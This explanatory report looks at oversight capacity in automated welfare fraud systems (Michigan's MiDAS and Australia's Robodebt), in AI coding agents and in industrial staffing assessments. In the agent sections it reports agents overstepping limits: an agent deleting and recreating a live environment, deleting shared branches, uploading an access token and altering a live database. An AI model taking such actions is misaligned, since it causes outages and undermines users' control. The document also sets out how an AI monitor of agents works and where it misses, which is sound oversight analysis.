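In Michigan, about 7% of fraud cases went to appeal (4,955 were resolved that way, and the other 62,784 were not appealed). If wrong findings were as likely to reach a judge as right ones, appeals could have corrected at most 7% of the wrong ones, even if judges made no mistakes. In layers of protection analysis, this would be a failure rate of at least 93%, compared with the 10% usually assumed for a person's response to an alarm.

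Even so, the hearings system could not keep up. Its backlog, which included other benefit disputes, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Another 62,784 appeals would have overwhelmed it. Because the agency had cut checking at the start of the process, a small number of judges had to do it on appeal.

Many people also had no realistic chance to appeal. Some learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had passed, and the notices did not mention that a good reason could excuse a late appeal. According to Michigan House Democrats, a state audit found that about 90% of calls to the agency in 2014 went unanswered, though the agency said the figure fell to 50% if repeat calls were not counted separately. In a 2021 ruling in the Cahoo case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that the manager of the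 collections unit had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers with questions about a finding to hang up and call customer service. Grifka took his payslips to the agency's office three times and was told to fill in more paperwork.

In Australia, a witness told the Royal Commission that many people on welfare lacked the means to take a case to a tribunal or the Federal Court (InDaily, *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog*, 2023).

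In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, an American appeals court viewed Michigan's procedures more favourably. It noted that the four remaining claimants had received questionnaires and notices, and could appeal at several levels before the state took any money. It granted immunity to two agency supervisors because no clearly established law prohibited what they had done, but did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The ruling is reasonable on the supervisors' liability, but a right to appeal protects few people if hardly anyone uses it.

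An appeal also corrects only one case, while the system keeps applying the rule that caused the error. When judges uphold only 8% of an agency's fraud findings, the losses are a warning, and someone in the agency needs to be responsible for responding to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal publish its significant first-level decisions on social security.

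### Whether the rule was to blame

Another explanation, supported by good evidence, is that the rules were wrong or unlawful, so extra caseworkers would only have applied them more slowly. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with Australian social security law. The first version of Robodebt, in 2015, relied on staff rather than the automated online system, but still raised debts from tax data when people did not reply. Michigan's investigators had to use the same decision rules as MiDAS, and 44% of the findings they handled were reversed on review. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim count of such cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

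Slowing the harm would still have helped a great deal. At 20,000 files a year, the Australian department would have needed 43 years to work through its first 866,857 cases, whereas 20,000 a week reduced that to 43 weeks. Within about four months of the full launch, newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, and nearly 100,000 people already had averaged debts. At the old pace, officers would have reviewed fewer than 7,000 cases in that time.

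The department had also used averaging before Robodebt, but the unreliable estimates did less damage when an officer had to confirm them. LSJ quotes the commission's finding that the department used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and with other information to support the result.

Michigan's figures show the same pattern, with 85% of findings wrong when the computer acted alone and 44% wrong when an investigator was involved. If the lower rate had applied throughout, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer wrong findings. But the cases that went to investigators may have been stronger to begin with, so the investigators may not account for the whole difference.

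So many decisions were wrong because of the rules, and so many people received wrong decisions partly because investigations were missing. More staff would have prevented errors only if their job was to gather evidence and they could reject the computer's result. Neither the rules nor the missing investigations explain why Robodebt lasted so long. Its faults were public by January 2017, but ministers defended it and it ran for almost three more years. In Michigan, a policy director said the agency had ignored his advice against the fraud rules. The agency's director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

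### Refunds and reforms

The Federal Court of Australia found Robodebt unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In May 2020 the government promised to refund payments towards averaged debts, and it later reduced the outstanding debts to zero, according to the Ombudsman's report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2021). The department had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The government settled a class action in November 2020, the day before the trial was due to start. Consequences for individual officials took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

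Michigan began refunding $20.8 million after its review, and a federal settlement in 2017 ended the state's practice of averaging wages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could also seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October (Michigan Public, 2022). The agency signed a contract to replace MiDAS the next year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023).

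The two governments' reforms put the main check at different points. For automated decisions, the Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations, published rules and a body to audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted its recommendations, at least in principle. These measures would make errors easier to find and appeal, but would not require a person to investigate before the decision goes out. Michigan changed what must happen before the decision. The US Department of Labor had told the state agency that an automated system could not decide fraud cases, and state law now forbids fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

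## AI agents and the people who check their work

An AI agent can delete a database in seconds, and an appeal, which can return money to someone wrongly accused of fraud, cannot restore the data. Users therefore often want a check before an agent acts as well as afterwards. Most public statistics on how people supervise agents come from programming, where a programmer describes a task in ordinary language and a coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back.

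People check agents in four main ways, and companies often combine them.

| Method | What a person has to do | What happens when agents multiply and reviewers do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts | Approve or reject each action before the agent takes it | Agents stand idle waiting for answers, or people approve without reading |
| Review of finished work | Read the result before anyone uses it | Unreviewed work piles up, or each piece gets less time |
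| Spot checks | Examine a sample of past work | Reviewers find as many faults as before and miss many more |
| Automatic monitors | Respond when software raises an alert | Alerts increase until the people on duty cannot answer them all |

If 2% of finished tasks contain a serious fault and a reviewer examines 50 random tasks a day, the reviewer finds one fault a day on average, whether the agents finish 1,000 tasks or 10,000. But the number of faults that get through rises from 19 a day to 199. The spot checks still give a fair estimate of how often the agents go wrong, but they catch very few of the faults.

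*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what human oversight requires, partly in response to laws such as the EU's AI Act. An organisation has to assign and train particular people, who need to understand the system well enough to see when they should step in and have the power to do so. Giving them the responsibility without that power creates an "illusion of human control".

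### Approving by habit

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. They approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But about 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

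To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

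These testers failed 86% of the time, far above the 10% usually assumed for alarms. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, because the stakes did not change.

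Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submits for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about preference rather than danger, but they show that the same people do not approve everything. Plans come up less often than commands, and their purpose is easier to see.

### Longer runs and more work to review

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. A typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

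New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. That is plausible, but it's hard to tell from the number of interruptions how closely anyone was watching. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing information or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow or was doing too much, and some happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

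Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that is hardest to check. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic cannot see any review that its customers carry out later.

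Agents also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. This is useful only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and robotaxis have the same limitation.

The number of agents is growing as well. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code users. In this mode another AI model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. One engineer at the self-driving company Nuro usually runs three or four sessions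 at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani calls the far end of this trend "management by exception", where a person steps in only when something fails. By the fan-out formula, one person can manage four agents if each runs for 3 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, or 28 if each runs for 27 minutes before needing that minute. But the formula leaves out the time it takes to review what the agents produce. If four agents each leave three changes overnight, an engineer has twelve to review in the morning, which takes six hours at half an hour each.

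Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because more productive teams adopted it first. If reviewers were already busy 75% of the time, 25% more work would raise that to about 94%, and in the simple queue model the average wait for a review would be five times as long. Teams under that pressure may start approving finished code as quickly as they approved the prompts.

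### Outages at Amazon

In December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

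Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reported that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

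Both accounts can be true, since the agent may have chosen a destructive action and the permissions may have allowed it. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage whoever made the mistake, but a second person might also have asked why anyone needed to delete a working system. Amazon evidently saw some value in having a second person check, because its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

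The following March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that other news organisations had obtained. One draft, prepared for a meeting, listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. A senior vice-president wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems.

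Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. That explains the size of the outage better than the error itself. The engineer was in a position to catch the bad advice before it affected the live system, but either did not check it or could not tell that it was out of date.

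*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon was going to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any such rule. If it had, each of these changes would have needed a senior engineer's time, and there are fewer senior engineers than junior and mid-level ones.

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, but the published evidence does not show whether the cuts contributed to the outages. Roytburg discusses the two together but reports no evidence that one caused the other, and Amazon did not mention staffing in its statements. Most of the October cuts fell on middle managers. Showing a link would require knowing who used to review such changes, whether those people had left, and whether the faulty changes would have gone to them.

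Anthropic has recorded mishaps with its own agents in an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three mishaps to agents taking more initiative than the user intended. It doesn't describe the damage or say who, if anyone, was reviewing the work, so these cases aren't evidence about staffing either.

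### More flaws than people can fix

The search for security flaws in software shows more clearly what happens when AI speeds up one step and people still have to do the next. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find such flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and which is often maintained by small teams. It reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, who have to write, test and release a fix.

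The table combines Anthropic's published running totals (2026) with figures for 2 November 2026 from *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German website KIberblick.

| Stage | Number | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | AI models |
| Findings checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | Security researchers |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic |
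| Reported flaws known to have a fix | 629 | Maintainers |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a more critical count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. KIberblick explains that the larger count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 includes only those marked as fixed in the ledger. About 12% of the reported flaws have a fix by the larger count and 4% by the smaller.

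Maintainers have been fixing flaws faster than those percentages suggest. According to Luta Security, Anthropic's totals in May were 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. By November the share with a fix had doubled, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and fixed roughly three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings and 15 new fixes between September and November. It uses the smaller count of fixes, and Anthropic updates its ledger only occasionally, so the true number of fixes was probably higher.

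AI can also write fixes, but Luta Security points out that a person still has to confirm that a fix does not break anything else. People are also short of time earlier in the process. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

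Anthropic's new service lets maintainers receive reports that nobody has checked. The company had already sent nearly 5,000 of these to projects that asked for them. Reports arrive sooner, but maintainers must check them themselves. *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's page about the service, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends it only for those that can keep up with verified reports.

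The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, say that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones and nine were awaiting assessment. Anthropic says that 94.2% of checked findings are genuine. That figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts as genuine both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. One project's experience cannot show how accurate the rest are. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because there were so many, and asked people to post them publicly.

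Delays in fixing flaws are not always dangerous. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of only two that attackers have used, so maintainers may be right to leave many of the others until later. The totals also exclude any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix privately in their own products. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about security flaws.

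KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. By its own account, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. A high fix rate is easier to reach with so few reports, but the comparison suggests that maintainers fix a larger share of reported flaws when someone has already checked them.

None of this required anyone to cut a job. The maintainers' work grew because somebody else's search became much faster.

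### An AI monitor in place of a reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented attempt to replace human approval with an AI monitor. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A quick filter screens the rest, erring on the side of blocking, and a slower check reviews whatever it flags. The monitor receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

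The monitor can check far more actions than a person could, and it does not get tired. When Anthropic gave it the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length. The published totals also show how often the monitor and the testers made the same mistake.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 |
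| Monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the monitor would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A company therefore can't treat them as independent safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Attentive testers would have helped more, but evidently few people pay attention to permission prompts.

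The monitor did less well on real mistakes. It missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that the agent could overwrite its history. The agents had presumably misread their instructions in the same way. The main weakness of using one AI model to check another is that similar models may misunderstand the same sentence.

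Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the monitor less strongly than the experiment does, because people chose which mode to use and may have used the two modes for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

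The monitor is very likely an improvement for someone who was clicking through the prompts or had switched them off. Anthropic says it may be worse for someone who read every command carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he already checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro goes back to manual approval when the agent is reviewing a colleague's code.

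Someone or something also has to handle the actions a monitor flags. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a monitor that approved routine actions, about 90% of them all, and sent sensitive ones to a person. If 100 agents each made 100 requests a day, a system like that would still send people 1,000 requests a day. Auto mode avoids most of this load by returning the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The user is involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

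The user may be asleep at 2 a.m., and if the agent is running in a mode with no way to ask anyone, the software ends the run. That is sensible for most programming, where stopping usually means losing a night's work. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a live database could leave it in a worse state, so someone would have to be on call to finish or undo the change. If a monitor can only send alerts, someone has to be on call for every agent it watches.

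## Testing a smaller crew before the cut, and the rules that require it

A company can test a smaller crew while it still employs the larger one. The best-known method in the process industries is the one Brabazon and Conlin developed in 2001 for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE calls it "essential guidance" for assessing staffing before and after a change. Assessors use it to look for signs that a crew is too small to deal with a hazardous event, not to calculate the right number of people. A company whose crew fails the assessment can often fix the problem without hiring anyone.

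The first half, the physical assessment, checks whether the crew could detect, diagnose and recover from particular events in time. It has six principles:

- Skilled operators supervise the process continuously and can intervene.
- Phone calls, paperwork, visitors and nuisance alarms do not distract them from real alarms.
- Any extra information they need for a diagnosis is accessible, correct and easy to understand.
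- The control room has reliable communications with people outside, and a backup that would not fail for the same reason.
- Anyone whose help they need can arrive in time.
- In an emergency, somebody else handles time-consuming jobs such as calling the fire brigade.

To check these principles, an assessment team works through eight trees of mostly yes/no questions. The first three trees deal with detection and the other five with diagnosis and recovery. The right-hand column gives examples of how a cut could matter.

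| Tree | Main question | How a staff cut could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is there always someone in the control room? | A lone operator has to leave it to check equipment |
| 2 | Does the operator have tasks away from the console? | The operator takes over permits, which are at another desk |
| 3 | What else does the operator do while monitoring? | Calls that a colleague used to answer now come to the console |
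| 4 | Does diagnosis require more information? | Nobody else is there to find a drawing or read another screen |
| 5 | Does diagnosis require help? | The experienced colleague is now on call at home |
| 6 | Who carries out the recovery? | The post of the person who closed the valve has gone |
| 7 | Does recovery require contact with people outside? | Only one helper is left, and that person's radio may fail |
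| 8 | What else must the operator do during recovery? | The operator also has to sound the site alarm and phone for help |

The team works through the trees again for each scenario, and the scenarios must include the worst consequences and the heaviest workload, which may come from different events. The Energy Institute's 2004 user guide recommends very specific scenarios, such as a leak at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in winter with the shift manager at the far end of the site. It also suggests moving markers around a site plan, because a person can't be in two places at once. In one of its sample timelines, the fire service is not ready to fight a fire until 54 minutes after a leak starts. If the leak is likely to ignite sooner, the crew on site has to stop it.

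The assessment depends on people who do the job now. At the trial sites, other employees and people who had been operators there a few years earlier said they were not close enough to the control room's work to complete the trees. A manager who once worked in the control room is therefore a poor substitute for the current crew.

### An operator with only a pager

Suppose a lone operator sometimes leaves the control room for up to 25 minutes to inspect pumps. One kind of leak becomes unrecoverable 15 minutes after its first alarm, and alarms can reach the operator outside only by pager. The first tree goes as follows.

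| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Is the control room continuously staffed? | No |
| Where does the operator go? | To the pumps |
| What is the longest absence? | 25 minutes |
| Is that longer than it takes for the event to become unrecoverable? | Yes, by 10 minutes |
| How does the operator learn of an alarm while away? | By pager |
| Can the pager fail? | Yes, through a flat battery or a lost signal |
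| Is there a backup? | No, so the arrangement fails |

Because any device can fail, the method's guidance on the question "Can it fail?" accepts a device if the team can show that its failure rate is as low as reasonably practicable. The Energy Institute thinks a single device is unlikely to meet that standard.

The company could hire a second operator, but it has other options.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What the team still has to check |
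| --- | --- | --- |
| A siren with its own power supply | The operator hears the alarm if the pager fails | Whether the operator can then act in time |
| A copy of the screens in a nearby control room that always has staff | Somebody else sees the alarm | Whether those people know the process and can stop it |
| A limit of ten minutes on absences | The operator is normally back in time | What happens if the operator falls or is delayed |
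| An automatic shutdown | The plant stops without the operator | Whether the shutdown is reliable and leaves the plant safe |

With the siren, the arrangement may pass the first tree but still fail another. If the operator is 13 minutes' walk from the controls and needs three minutes to diagnose and stop the leak, the response takes 16 minutes even when the siren works perfectly, and the arrangement fails the sixth tree.

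One of the trial sites had much the same problem. *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and Brabazon, 2001) describes a unit where one operator ran both the control room and the plant, and also loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. The team tested the unit against two events that had both happened there in the previous two years. It failed the first, second and sixth trees for a toxic gas leak at night, and the sixth for a pipe that a contractor damaged during the day.

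None of the suggested remedies required hiring. One was a "man down" alarm, which would contact the security staff if the operator did not respond to warnings after 15 and 30 seconds. Others were an emergency stop in the control room, automatic isolation valves, cameras, and a copy of the screens in a nearby control room with permanent staff. A security guard could help an injured operator but probably couldn't stop the leak, so the valves would do more to protect people nearby. The cheapest remedy was a notice telling contractors to report a leak to security if they found the control room empty.

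An earlier hazard study had already identified the alarm and the emergency stop, so the trees partly confirmed what people at the site knew. The notice for contractors came from the new assessment.

### The organisation behind the crew

The second half of the method uses ladders, which are graded descriptions of practice from poor to best. There are twelve according to the report's summary, but only eleven appear in its appendix. Of these, seven cover the people on duty, including their awareness of the plant, teamwork, fatigue and training, and four cover the organisation, including how it manages change. Each ladder has a line between unacceptable and acceptable practice. The team starts at the bottom and stops at the first rung that the site does not fully meet, even if the site meets some higher rungs.

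The bottom rung of the teamwork ladder is a site with no support staff, where managers assume the crew will cope. On the next rung, helpers are on call and managers assume they will arrive in time. On the third, helpers work elsewhere on the site and come if their own area can spare them. All three are unacceptable. The lowest acceptable rung requires support staff in the same production area whose defined duties include helping the crew. A company that replaced them with an engineer on call at home would therefore fall below the acceptable level.

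Another ladder covers whether operators are willing to take costly action, such as shutting down the plant. The acceptable level requires that operators not fear a reprimand for a shutdown they felt was justified, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. This matters more after a cut, because a smaller crew may have to shut down the plant more often.

Some managers who saw the method at a seminar wanted an overall score. Brabazon and Conlin refused to provide one because good results on some ladders could hide bad results on others. For example, a site with excellent training records but exhausted operators might get a respectable average.

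The Energy Institute's 2004 guide extended the method to automated plant. It added guidance on using the trees and ladders there, and a new ladder with separate questions for operators and managers. The guide warns that teams tend to assume recovery will be easy because the plant has an emergency shutdown system. They should test what operators believe about how that system works, and find out whether operators would wait for approval before using it. The Lewis team made the same kind of assumption about the satellite's safe mode.

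### Changes that must not lower the rating

Before making a cut, the company assesses its existing arrangements, then assesses the proposed ones on paper and revises the plan until their rating is equal or better. It repeats the assessment within six months of making the change. The rule covers anything that could alter the rating, so the company also has to assess a new shift pattern, an upgrade to the control system, or the loss of an administrator who answers the phones in an emergency.

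The rule is sensible, but it can miss a decline in performance. If a response that used to take 12 of the 15 minutes available now takes 14, the crew still passes and the rating stays the same, even though the spare time has fallen from three minutes to one. A company should compare response times as well as ratings.

The assessment is one part of management of change. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* advises companies to list every task that people do now, including unofficial and emergency duties, check who will do each one afterwards, and test the new arrangement against possible emergencies. It warns, "Don't staff for normal operation only", and tells companies not to cut staff before the required actions are complete. BP's reviewers had recommended a second board operator at Texas City, but the refinery never fully carried out the recommendation.

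HSE cites a 1992 fire at Hickson & Welch in Castleford, England, which killed five employees. It broke out while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained unstable sludge. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had arranged the cleaning, and they reported to an overworked area manager. An assessment limited to the control room would probably have missed the overload, which was in management.

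Workload usually rises during the change because people are training and writing new procedures. HSE therefore recommends making changes in phases and providing extra cover. It also wants companies to be ready to reverse the decision, and to start measuring things like overtime and maintenance backlogs before the change for later comparison.

British nuclear sites face stricter legal control. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, sets out the relevant licence condition. An operator must control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety, classify the change by its importance, and document why it is safe. The regulator can order the operator to halt the change. Each site must also work out its own minimum staff complement, a number the law does not set. This is the smallest number of qualified people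 who must always be present for safe running and an emergency response.

ONR expects companies to validate that minimum with evidence such as emergency exercises, simulator trials or the 2001 method. It notes that a lesser event with no clear procedure may be harder for the crew than the most serious accident, because it may require more decisions. It also says there is no empirical basis for the workload ranges analysts sometimes use, such as keeping people busy 50–80% of the time. Showing that operators are busy 60% of the time therefore doesn't show that they could handle an emergency.

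### What trials and later users found

The method costs little compared with a year's savings from removing a post staffed around the clock. Brabazon and Conlin estimate that a group needs about 45 minutes for each scenario and an hour for each ladder. A site with 15 scenarios would need about 22 hours of meetings, or eight sessions at the recommended limit of three hours, with five to ten people attending.

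The trials also showed why someone independent should run the meetings. At one site, the operations manager placed the crew on the top rung for teamwork. That rung requires a review of the crew's ability to recover the plant whenever staffing changes, but the assessors found no evidence that the site had a way to assess changes in control room staff, and rated it one rung lower. The same site passed the trees for all 15 scenarios, including five in the early hours, though one of its operators said he felt sleepy on every night shift. The trees deal with where people are and what equipment they have, so a site can pass them with a drowsy crew, and the fatigue ladders are meant to cover drowsiness.

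About 20 industry representatives attended the seminar in September 2000. One complained that the method was "very subjective and dependent on the auditor", and another doubted that it would fully identify unacceptable risks. Some thought the lines on the ladders were too high, and others too low. The bigger gap in the evidence is that the trials did not compare the method's findings with how well crews performed in emergencies. They tested only whether people could use the method and whether its findings seemed credible.

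Wright and King (2020) report in *Safe staffing levels* that users have generally found the method practical. The main criticism is that it concentrates on how the control room identifies and responds to incidents. It was not designed to determine how many maintenance workers, field operators or firefighters a site needs, and it does not necessarily allow for sickness or training. Wright and King suggest adding these after working out how many people each task requires. If the tasks need four people and other duties take up a quarter of each person's time, the site needs 5.3 people (4 ÷ 0.75), or roughly one more. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on ensuring safe staffing levels* helps companies choose among a wider range of methods.

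Wright and King also describe a cut that the 2001 method was not suited to test. A site that was closing down was reducing its shifts but still needed a constant water supply, and nobody knew whether enough people would be left to respond if the supply failed. Staff would have one hour to fetch, lay and connect hoses, start generators and pumps, and open a valve. Analysts listed the tasks in order, estimated how long each would take, and assigned them to named posts. The site then set a minimum number of control room and field staff. The time estimates came from talking through the job at a desk, so a drill with real hoses on a winter night would be better evidence.

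### One airline pilot during the cruise

In aviation, a regulator studied a crew reduction before allowing it. On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Some flights that now need three pilots could then operate with two.

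The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in 2025. It concluded that, with today's cockpits, there was not enough evidence that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The main concerns were:

- A lone pilot might become ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing.
- Nobody would be there to catch the pilot's mistakes.
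- The resting pilot might be groggy after being woken suddenly, an effect called sleep inertia.
- The lone pilot would still need to use the toilet.

These problems are familiar from control rooms. As with any fallback, the aircraft must be able to fly safely on its own until the other pilot is awake and ready to take over.

Airbus has studied having only one pilot at the controls during cruise on its A350 airliner, and Dassault has studied the same for its Falcon 10X business jet. Supporters argue that cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight. They think a cockpit designed for one person could monitor the pilot's condition, handle more emergencies automatically and keep the aircraft safe until the second pilot returned. Pilots' unions oppose the plan and want two rested pilots at the controls.

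The study found that equal safety had not been shown, which is enough to refuse permission if the burden of proof is on those who want the change. It did not show how many more accidents there would be with a single pilot. It also judged existing cockpits, so it does not refute the manufacturers, who are proposing better ones. EASA's next step was to look at new cockpit technology, which could first be proven on flights that still have two pilots. A refinery could similarly run its new automation with the full crew before removing anyone.

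### Minimum crews at nuclear plants

American nuclear rules have traditionally set crew sizes directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a table of the minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators, who can direct the others. The minimum depends on the number of reactors, how many are running, and how many control rooms they share.

| Plant with all its reactors running | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
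| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Three reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The rules also require a licensed person at the controls of each fuelled reactor, plus a senior operator in the control room while a reactor is running. The NRC wrote these rules for large reactors, and the staffing table only covers up to three reactors.

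NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. Under the traditional rule, that room would have needed at least 13 people, one for each reactor plus a senior operator. NuScale proposed six. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already commissioned a report on how to judge requests for exemptions from such rules, *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*.

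NuScale analysed the operators' tasks to find the most demanding combinations, then built a simulator of the control room. Crews dealt with problems on several reactors at once while observers assessed their workload and checked whether they completed the necessary tasks and kept track of the plant's condition. The NRC accepted the six-person crew. NuScale later tested a smaller crew, and in 2021 the NRC approved a plan for three licensed operators to run all 12 reactors.

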